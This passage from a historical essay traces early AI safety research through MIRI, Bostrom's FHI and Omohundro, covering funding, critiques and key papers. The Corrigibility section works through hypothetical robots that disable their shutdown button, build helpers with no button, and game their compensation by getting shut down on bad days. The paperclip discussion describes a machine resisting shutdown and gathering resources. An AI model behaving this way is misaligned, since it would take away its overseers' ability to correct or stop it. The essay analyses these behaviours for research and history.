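and acts if the score is at least 40. The number *k* says how much more weight an objection has than a vote in favour. The percentages here are invented, and refer to what people would want after the extrapolation.

| Action | For | Against | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 3 |
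|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a fatal disease | 97% | 1% | 96 | 94 |
| End the farming of animals | 70% | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Unite everyone in one religion | 55% | 40% | 15 | −65 |

With *k* = 1 the AI closes every cattle farm on earth, and with *k* = 3 it leaves them alone, even though people's wishes are the same in both cases. A programmer who chooses *k* therefore has some of the power over the future that the plan was supposed to take away from programmers. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes as they would wish it to, which suggests asking humanity to choose *k*. But people will disagree about *k* too, and the AI would need a value of *k* to settle that disagreement.

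A defender could set *k* very high, so that the AI did only what almost everyone would want, such as preventing human extinction. This is sensible for a machine that nobody can correct later, but it assumes that people's wishes become more alike as they learn more, which Yudkowsky hoped but could not show. If their wishes grow apart instead, the AI might do hardly anything, and a less careful group could then build a more active one.

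In practice, nobody knew how to predict what one person would want after centuries of reflection, let alone several billion people. Yudkowsky knew the paper was provisional, and joked that it should not become dreadfully obsolete until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight.

### From a subsistence salary to a million dollars a year

The institute had very little money. In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson appealed for $10,000, which larger donors would match, to pay Yudkowsky "a subsistence salary". One supporter had pledged $2,000 of the matching funds. Emerson also thanked the donors for March and April by name. Edwin Evans had given $7,000, Mikko Rauhala had given $1,200, two people had given $200 each, and five others gave between $10 and $150 a month. If the monthly donors gave in both months, the total was $9,160.

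In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a campaign that matched donations to the institute up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisers. In 2007 he gave $125,000, and two other large donors gave nearly $200,000 between them. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, joined Evans in matching gifts of up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11.

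In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the Singularity Institute, more than Yudkowsky earned in a year. Labenz had become the institute's chief operating officer by April 2010.

GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, questioned the institute's staff in February 2011. Open Philanthropy (2011) has posted notes of the conversation, which give Yudkowsky's salary as $80,000. Michael Vassar, the president, earned $60,000, Willey Labenz about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Some visitors received only room and board, and others also received $1,500 a month. The staff estimated the institute's income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000, or between a third and a half.

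Tax filings show a somewhat larger organisation. The table uses figures from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Events and other programmes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 756 | 159 | 645 |
| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 282 | 956 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 295 | 1,314 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 1 | 702 |
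| 2014 | 1,128 | 1,238 | 7 | 948 |

In 2012 and 2013 the institute also received more than $300,000 a year from selling assets. In 2014 it lost money on such sales, so donations exceeded its total income.

The fourth column is mostly income from the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that the institute first held at Stanford University in May 2006. Scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists gave talks there on AI, brain research and human enhancement. The summit was slightly profitable by 2011, and it attracted donors as well as ticket income. It was meant for a general audience, so it would have been of little use to a researcher with technical work to present, such as a new proof about self-modifying machines.

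### Mailing lists, a blog and a Harry Potter story

Yudkowsky did most of his early publishing by email. In February 2000 he started a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling an idea about the future is. He later announced the institute's tax-exempt status on the Extropians mailing list, which was for people who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits.

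A member of these lists could post a draft in the morning and have several criticisms by evening, whereas two chapters that Yudkowsky wrote in 2005 for an academic book on global catastrophes did not appear until 2008. But most of the critics on SL4 had joined because they already took superintelligence seriously. They could find errors in the steps of an argument but seldom questioned its premises, which a hostile referee might have done.

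From 2006 Yudkowsky also wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started, and in February 2009 he founded the community blog LessWrong. He had come to believe that people reasoned badly about AI because they reasoned badly in general, so he wrote hundreds of essays on probability, evidence and self-deception. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits LessWrong with an important role in recruitment, since many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of the institute there.

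Yudkowsky's most successful publication was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began releasing in 2010. In it, Harry investigates magic by experiment. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across its work through the novel.

University researchers mostly ignored all this. It is hard to tell how much of their silence was disapproval, because papers not submitted to journals received no reviews and few computer science professors would have known that SL4 existed. An important exception came in December 2009, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Friendly AI in the third edition of the standard AI textbook. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, acknowledged that the subject was speculative and had no experimental milestones, and that top researchers were hard to attract.

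### Holden Karnofsky's critique

The charity evaluator GiveWell produced the most thorough outside assessment of the institute. GiveWell (2010) had already written that the risks of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky studied the matter for two more years. He corresponded with Tallinn in 2011, after a phone call that also included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

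Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a post on LessWrong, argued that supporting the institute might even make an AI catastrophe more likely. He had three main objections to its case:

- An AI that maximises a "Friendly" utility function would be extremely dangerous even if very careful people had written the function, because one mistake in it could be fatal.
- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. It could instead be a *tool*, like a route planner that displays the best way to the airport and leaves the driving to the user. People could inspect a tool's advice before they followed it.
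- The institute's work would matter only if a long series of conditions held. Someone would have to develop a theory of Friendliness in time, for instance, and that theory would have to suit the kind of AI that people eventually built.

Wiener had recommended something close to tool AI for decisions about nuclear war. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful planner is harder to supervise than a route planner. A driver can see at a glance that a route runs through a lake, but if a machine offers a 10,000-step plan for curing cancer, people may be unable to tell what else the plan would do. The machine also needs some internal standard for choosing that plan over others, and a badly stated standard would cause the same trouble in a tool as in an agent.

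Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer for problems whose solutions people cannot check, but Karnofsky's point still holds for the many they can. The reply also did little to support Yudkowsky's own plan, because if experts cannot verify a cure for cancer, they are unlikely to be able to verify a calculation of what humanity would want after centuries of reflection.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. He thought it had produced little to support its staff's high opinion of their own reasoning, and had few endorsements from people with relevant achievements. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation, though he noted that the institute's representatives did not rely on it. A one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people is worth 7,000 lives in expectation, but a donor who accepts this reasoning has to give money to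 anyone who makes a large enough claim.

After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect for reasons the institute had never properly explained in writing. He put the tool argument in the second group. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour.

### A new name and a turn to mathematics

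Within a year the institute had given up much of what Karnofsky found unconvincing. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Californian company that ran courses on new technology, and soon afterwards it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Sources disagree about when the Singularity Institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 2012 in its summary and 30 January 2013 in its detailed list. The later date is right, because it is the date on the institute's own announcement. The institute's *Transparency and Financials* puts the end of the old name in February 2013, when the new website opened. The 2012 date probably comes from the sale of the Summit, which included the old name.

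MIRI now concentrated on mathematics. It had held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection from 11 to 18 November 2012, and over the next few years it invited mathematicians and computer scientists to many more. The participants worked on simplified versions of problems that MIRI expected any self-improving machine to face.

One of these problems, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, is a version of Good's question of how a docile machine could make sure that its successor was docile too. Suppose machine B will take any action that it can prove to be safe, and machine A will build B only if A can prove that B will do no harm. A must then prove that whatever B proves is true. If both machines reason from the same axioms, A has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

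Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. If a system can prove "if I can prove *S*, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S* itself. A consistent system can therefore prove that its proofs of *S* are reliable only when it can already prove *S*. Machine A can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own, but that successor would have to build one with weaker axioms still. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, whereas in an intelligence explosion each generation is more capable.

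This was a precise problem, and a logician could work on it without any opinion about the future. It is less clear that solving it would make any real machine safer. People trust colleagues without proving theorems about them, and today's neural networks don't choose their actions by formal proof.

### *Corrigibility*

*Corrigibility*, MIRI's best-known paper of this period, examines what utility function would make an agent accept correction. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford in 2014 for the AAAI workshop on AI and ethics in Austin. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses its off switch, does nothing to prevent or encourage the pressing, and builds the same behaviour into any machines it makes.

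The obvious design gives the agent one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down and applies if someone presses a shutdown button. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a utility of 10 for a normal day's work and 2 for an orderly shutdown, and there is a 50% chance that its operator will press the button. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it disables the button, which takes a little time and lowers its utility by 1, it gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. Raising the utility of a shutdown to 12 does not help, because the robot will then press the button itself.

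Armstrong had proposed a way to balance the two. When someone presses the button, the robot receives an extra amount that makes up exactly for what it has lost:

U = U_S + (expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if someone does)

In the example, the extra amount is 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It would still get only 9 if it disabled the button, so it leaves the button alone.

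The four researchers showed that this solution also has faults. The robot no longer has a reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's wiring is in its way and tearing it out would raise its score from 10 to 11, the robot will tear it out. For the same reason, it may build helper robots that have no button.

A subtler fault is that the robot can raise its score by getting itself shut down on bad days. Suppose the day's orders will be worth either 20 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 10. The robot could arrange for someone to press the button whenever the orders are worth 0. The button then goes unpressed only on good days, so the expected value "if nobody presses" rises to 20. The compensation rises with it, and the robot now expects 20 every day without moving any extra boxes.

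None of the proposals in the paper met all the conditions, and the problem remained open. This was a modest result after fourteen years, but outsiders could use it. Turing and Good had discussed the off switch only in words, while *Corrigibility* put the question into equations in which other researchers could find mistakes.

### Transhumanism and its critics

Some later critics objected more to the origins of MIRI's arguments than to the arguments themselves. Timelines Wiki describes AI safety between 2000 and 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. The Singularity Institute was open about this connection. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005, and in the 2004 bulletin Emerson listed genetic engineering among the possible routes to the singularity.

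In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres placed this history within that of seven overlapping movements, which they abbreviated as TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, Extropianism, the rationalism of LessWrong and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres traced the movements to early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also ranked people by intelligence and hoped to breed better ones. They argued that the wish to build AGI comes from the same ideal, and that it leads companies to build systems too loosely defined for anyone to test, while harming workers and marginalised groups. They recommended building systems with narrow, well-specified purposes instead.

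The historical connection is partly sound, and Good's remark about specially bred people shows that it predates the Singularity Institute. The critique also helps explain some of the institute's choices, since people who expected superintelligence to end disease and death had a strong motive to build it and less reason to ask whether anyone should.

It does not show that the arguments about control are wrong. Wiener came to the problem of badly stated purposes by thinking about checkers programs, and Weld and Etzioni encountered it in a program that tidied disks. The shutdown button in *Corrigibility* poses the same difficulty whatever its designers think of transhumanism. Gebru and Torres concluded that companies should not be building AGI, and MIRI has since reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

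### MIRI in 2026

Karnofsky went on to help lead Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and became an important source of MIRI's money. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, saying it did so "despite our strong reservations" about the research. By July 2022 it had given more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Cryptocurrency investors gave even more in some years, and MIRI's income reached $25.6 million in 2021. Evans, who gave $7,000 in 2004, is now one of the ten donors who have each given at least $500,000.

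More money did not produce a solution. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default because it feared others might misuse it. In 2023 it shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, after concluding that further AI development would probably end in human extinction. It formed a team to study how governments could control AI, and it calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in 2025.

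The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Form 990* (2025), its tax filing for 2024, still gives the purpose the institute adopted in 2013, that smarter-than-human intelligence should have a positive impact. MIRI received $595,907 in donations in 2024 and, according to ProPublica, spent $6.5 million, including $599,970 in pay for Yudkowsky. It covered most of the difference from savings and had $15.2 million left at the end of the year, enough for about three more years at the same rate.

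## Nick Bostrom and the route through philosophy, 1997 to 2014

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom pursued much the same question as Yudkowsky, but from within universities. According to Asterisk, he studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at the University of Gothenburg, then took postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky also posted. By 2001 he was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

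Computer scientists generally expect a colleague to produce a program or a proof, as Weld and Etzioni did, whereas philosophers often publish arguments about situations that have never occurred, and need no laboratory to do so. In *Predictions from philosophy?*, posted on his website that April, Bostrom (1997) proposed a kind of philosophy that would aim to make predictions. He thought that rapid technological change had made some factual questions urgent, and that philosophers could help answer them.

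### A forecast from the size of the brain

Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that superhuman AI might well arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He wrote the first version in 1997 and had added four postscripts by 2008. His definition of superintelligence included "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills".

He began by estimating how much computing the brain does. It has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits:

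10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second and treated it as an upper limit, because many neurons seem to duplicate one another's work. For a lower estimate he used a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the human retina with a program that did a similar job and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The fastest computer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom then worked out when supercomputers would reach these speeds if their own speed doubled every 12 or 18 months.

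| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled up from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| Every neuron separately | 10¹⁷ | 16 | 2015 | 2024 |

For the software, he offered "a wild guess" that in about fifteen years neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them.

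The hardware arrived on time. In his October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM machine had passed the lower estimate but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. Either the lower estimate was too low or software was the harder part. In 2008 he added that he had meant to outline only one side of the case, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

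He was also right to expect progress in software from neural networks that learn, but he thought that backpropagation, the usual way of training them, worked badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers later used it to train far larger networks.

Bostrom wrote little about control in the paper. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would obey people or at least not harm them. He predicted that people would probably build one even without that guarantee, because profit, military advantage and curiosity would be stronger than any attempt at a ban.

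### Extinction as a subject for research

Bostrom's "Existential Risks" appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had founded. The paper defined the term and classified such risks. One risk it describes is a badly programmed superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, someone asks the superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

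The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but Bostrom put it in a list with nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroids. A reader who had no opinion about AI could therefore compare AI with dangers that governments already studied. He argued that people usually manage risks by trial and error, which is impossible for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. He also thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%, but this was a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

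"Astronomical Waste" (2003) explained why Bostrom thought such risks mattered more than almost anything else. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a 10-million-year delay in reaching that future would lose 1% of its value, and so would a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should therefore accept a very long delay in return for slightly more safety. This conclusion depends on valuing the happiness of people who may never exist as much as that of people alive now, which many philosophers reject. But extinction would also kill everyone alive, so people who reject that premise can still think it worth preventing.

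### Paperclips and the independence of goals

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that superintelligence raises ethical problems quite distinct from those of existing automation. The six-page paper appeared in a volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. The paper contains the example for which he became best known, a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips.

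The machine works out that it could make more paperclips by converting the Earth, including the people on it, into a paperclip factory. It also has a reason to stop anyone who tries to interfere, because it would make no more paperclips if people switched it off. It does not hate anyone, and Samuel could still say that its programmers gave it the goal.

Asking the machine for a fixed number of paperclips may not remove the danger. Burden et al. describe Bostrom's example of a machine that must make a million paperclips and then shut down safely. The machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. Suppose it is 99.9% sure after one count and 99.99% sure after a second. If its utility is 1 for a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, the second count raises its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999. Further counts add less and less, but always something, so the utility function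 gives the machine no reason to stop, and it might convert the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

A designer could tell the machine to stop once it is 99% sure, or penalize it for each count. Either change would remove this fault, but the designer has to think of it first, and making paperclips is an unusually simple task. The goal "cure cancer" allows many more disastrous interpretations, such as experimenting on people against their will.

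In the 2003 paper, Bostrom recommended giving superintelligence friendliness as its highest goal and building it as soon as people could do so with great care, because it might protect humanity from other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology. Good had also wanted an early start, but had set a looser condition.

In "The Superintelligent Will", which the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* published in 2012, Bostrom stated the general claim behind the example. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one does not determine the position on the other.

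A chess program's skill, for example, does not determine its goal. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score it gives each position, the program searches just as far and as fast for the best way to lose. Building on work by Steve Omohundro, Bostrom also argued that machines with very different final goals would have similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

### The objection from moral reasoning

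Perhaps the most serious objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from a tradition in ethics associated with Immanuel Kant. If some things are really wrong, and reason can discover this, a machine that reasons better than people should discover it too. On this view, anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has a reason not to do it, and a rational agent acts on its reasons. A superintelligent machine would therefore see that it should not turn people into paperclips, and would not do so. Yudkowsky believed something like this in the late 1990s.

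Bostrom's reply depends on what he meant by intelligence, which Burden et al. quote him describing as "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general". A Kantian may be right that a perfectly rational being would also be good, but it does not follow that everything skilled at planning is rational in this fuller sense.

The reply works, but it may conflict with Bostrom's own 1998 definition, which required a superintelligence to surpass people in general wisdom. Most people would hesitate to call an obsession with paperclips wise, so a machine that makes nothing else may not qualify. It would still be dangerous, because it needs only skill at planning to defeat people. To show that people are safe, a Kantian would have to argue that nothing can plan that well without also acquiring moral insight and acting on it. Human history offers little support for this,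 since some very able planners have done terrible things.

The thesis is also weaker than it may seem, because it covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Someone can accept that a paperclip maximiser could exist and still expect engineers to build something better. To show that disaster is likely, Bostrom also needed to show that goals are hard to specify and mistakes are hard to correct, which he tried to do with other arguments. The thesis mainly counters the complacent belief that a sufficiently clever machine will be good without anyone's help.

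### The visionary fringe

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, expressed a low opinion of predictions about superhuman machines. Burden et al. quote his description of Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Rees later compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven.

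Kurzweil gave an exact date, 2045, and predicted 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century. Burden and his colleagues consider Rees's scepticism reasonable, because writers of that time had neither a formal theory nor observations to support such claims. Rees was not writing about Bostrom in this passage, and his own book is about dangers that might end civilisation. In 2012 he helped found CSER, at Cambridge, to study such dangers.

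Bostrom made a more cautious claim in the journal *Futures* at about the same time. He argued that there was a substantial probability that machines would outsmart people within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the possibility therefore deserved serious attention. Five commentators responded. Bostrom answered them in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* and reported that one, Ellen Jenkins, had objections but agreed that the possibility deserved serious attention. The argument and the criticism of it thus appeared in a specialist journal, though few computer scientists were likely to read them there.

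### David Chalmers and his critics

The philosopher David Chalmers, already famous for his work on consciousness, brought the subject to a larger academic audience. The organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit invited him to speak, and in 2010 he published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. That May he lectured on the singularity in Oxford, where he planned to ask which strategies would best ensure a good outcome, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Singularity* (2010).

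Chalmers found it strange that academics had neglected the idea, since Good had been an eminent academic. People had discussed it mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities. He suspected that academics had been put off because the idea seemed speculative, and he thought this was a shame.

David Chalmers divided Good's argument into smaller steps and stated what each one requires. Getting from a machine as intelligent as people to a more intelligent one requires an *extendible method*, one that people or machines can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces intelligent beings, but parents cannot do much to improve the method. Programming may be easier to improve.

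The improvements can continue to superintelligence only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had taken this for granted, but Chalmers stated it as a premise, so critics could dispute it directly.

The journal published 26 responses. Chalmers's reply, *The Singularity*, concentrated on those that engaged with his article in detail. The computer scientist Drew McDermott challenged the extendible method. In many problems the number of possibilities doubles with each added item, so a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no program can avoid this difficulty for all such problems. If they are right, McDermott argued, no method of building AI can be extended without limit in the way Chalmers needed.

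Researchers at the Singularity Institute answered that McDermott had set too high a standard. He required an extendible method to produce programs that could quickly solve every problem in a certain class, but a machine could be far more capable than people without doing so. This seems right, because people design computers even though they cannot solve those problems quickly either. McDermott's point is still a reason to expect smaller returns from each improvement, which makes a runaway explosion less certain.

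Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". He wrote that if the reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist and humanity would be doomed. He did not accept this conclusion, because he thought the reasoning was flawed. His objection challenges the claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, but not the view that one is possible and worth preparing for.

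The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) considered whether people could understand a machine's successors. He began from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, people could not understand it, because understanding depends on a shared way of life. A machine that had redesigned itself might be much harder to understand than a lion, which at least has a body and lives on the same planet as people. This possibility is a problem for any plan in which people inspect a machine's motives before they trust it.

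Other responses were less concerned with control. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offered "reality checks" on Chalmers's philosophical arguments. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised the article without necessarily agreeing with it. He described it as a mystery story with a cunning intellectual trap and wrote that Agatha Christie had never built a tighter plot.

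### The institute at Littlegate House

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005, but at first it spent little of its time on AI. According to the *FHI Final Report*, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. It shared an unattractive office building, Littlegate House, with Oxford's centre for practical ethics. Its first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of improving human abilities.

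The researchers sometimes chose topics because somebody would fund them, or because other academics would recognise them as proper research. They published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Someone from the institute said in a LessWrong comment that a shortage of private money forced them to seek academic grants and do less relevant work.

The *FHI Final Report* gives these figures for the institute's larger sources of money:

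| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
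| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The first four sources gave about £4.2 million in a decade, less than a third of the 2018 grant alone. Amlin funded research on the errors insurers share when they all use the same catastrophe models, which was only loosely related to the institute's own subject. Open Philanthropy had given more than $20 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, but the institute never spent a large part of the 2018 grant.

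The final report is inconsistent about when AI became important to the institute. According to its chapter on research, AI was a major focus "since the earliest days", but according to its history, AI risk was not a core part of the academic work before about 2010. The institute's appointments and conferences support the later date. It hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, and held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke there.

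The change began with a book on existential risks that Bostrom started writing in 2009, in which the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts, and people at the 2011 conference received an early manuscript. The book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. Its largest team eventually studied AI governance, and left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

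### *Superintelligence* and its reviewers

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book a "dense meditation" and noted that it had, curiously, appeared on the New York Times bestseller list. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI.

Bostrom's book gave critics the whole case in one place for the first time. Miles Brundage, who studied technology policy at Arizona State University, reviewed it favourably. Brundage (2015) wrote that the subject had previously been confined mostly to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists, and that Bostrom's treatment was clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive.

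Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, reviewed the book less favourably in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit, or that a large increase in it must bring a correspondingly large increase in power. He also thought Bostrom exaggerated how hard it would be to give a machine acceptable ethics. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who had died and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so the machine could not manipulate them.

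The idea is clever because it avoids the danger that a machine will change people's minds to suit itself. A list of forbidden acts is also less ambitious than *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which is based on what everyone would want. But a paperclip maximiser could predict exactly what the dead would have thought without acting on it, so the programmers would still have to make obeying the instruction the machine's real goal. In 2015 they could not even have written the instruction in code. Language models have since made that part easier, because people can give them such instructions in ordinary English, though the models do not always follow them.

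The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, criticised the assumption that the danger lies in faulty programming, arguing that Bostrom and similar writers treat a political problem as a technical one. In Pueyo's thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical problem, and companies use superintelligent machines in an economy with few legal restraints. Each company can reinvest what is left after paying wages, investors and taxes. Those with the most left grow fastest and replace the others, so competition pushes wages and payments to investors towards zero. The rules under which companies compete produce this goal without any programmer choosing it, and it eventually harms the rich as well.

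Pueyo also disputed Bostrom's expectation that in an enormously rich economy even a tiny share of the wealth would be a fortune. If the growth is mostly in online services, food may still be scarce. Someone whose income triples while the price of food rises fivefold can buy less to eat than before. The scenario assumes that governments hardly intervene, so it is more a warning about one policy than a forecast. The criticism is sound, because a machine that does what its owner asks may still be bad for everyone else. But the technical problem remains, since a society with better politics would also need machines that do what people ask.

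### Two accounts of the closure

Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, had learned of the decision the month before from a university IT technician who wanted his computer back.

The institute blamed the Faculty of Philosophy for its closure. In the *FHI Final Report*, Sandberg describes "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, including a freeze on hiring and fundraising from 2020 and a decision in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Staff invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid into the institute's account. Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted. He said the faculty had pressed the institute to conform, although most of its researchers were no longer philosophers.

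The university said it had decided to close the institute after considering the best structures for research, which it does regularly. It gave no other reason, but it acknowledged the institute's important contribution. Bostrom told Asterisk that the reason he was given was a lack of administrative capacity to manage the institute.

Former staff accept part of the blame. Sandberg admits that they invested too little in university politics and made serious mistakes in how they communicated with other departments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. The letter reached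 the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians list, in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the institute's decline. It did weaken the institute, which already had little support in the faculty.

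BioEdge's *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors* quotes the institute's farewell message, which said that AI laboratories, government agencies and specialised research centres now pursued topics that had once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". The Global Priorities Institute also studied large questions about the future under the same faculty's rules, and it was still open when Asterisk published its account in November 2024. Asterisk calls it less zany than Bostrom's institute and easier for other academics to understand.

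## Steve Omohundro's argument about the drives of goal-seeking machines, 2007 to 2008

In two papers, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal, however harmless it looks, would give a sufficiently capable machine reasons to improve itself, protect its goals, resist shutdown and gather resources. Bostrom built on these papers when he claimed that machines with very different final goals would share intermediate ones.

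Omohundro presented the longer paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), at that year's Singularity Summit. The shorter one, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), explains the argument more intuitively and adds some cases in which it fails. He used *drive* to mean a tendency that will be present in a machine unless something explicitly counteracts it, because it helps with so many different goals.

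### From physics to software that rewrites itself

Omohundro studied physics and mathematics at Stanford and took a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, according to *Innovative Ideas for a Better World* on his website. He then worked on a wide range of subjects, which he lists in *Scientific Contributions*. At the company Thinking Machines, he helped design a programming language for a computer with a very large number of processors. As a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, he co-founded a centre for research on complex systems. He later did research at the International Computer Science Institute and at NEC, the Japanese electronics company, and helped build a program that read lips. By 2007 he was running his own company, Self-Aware Systems, in Palo Alto.

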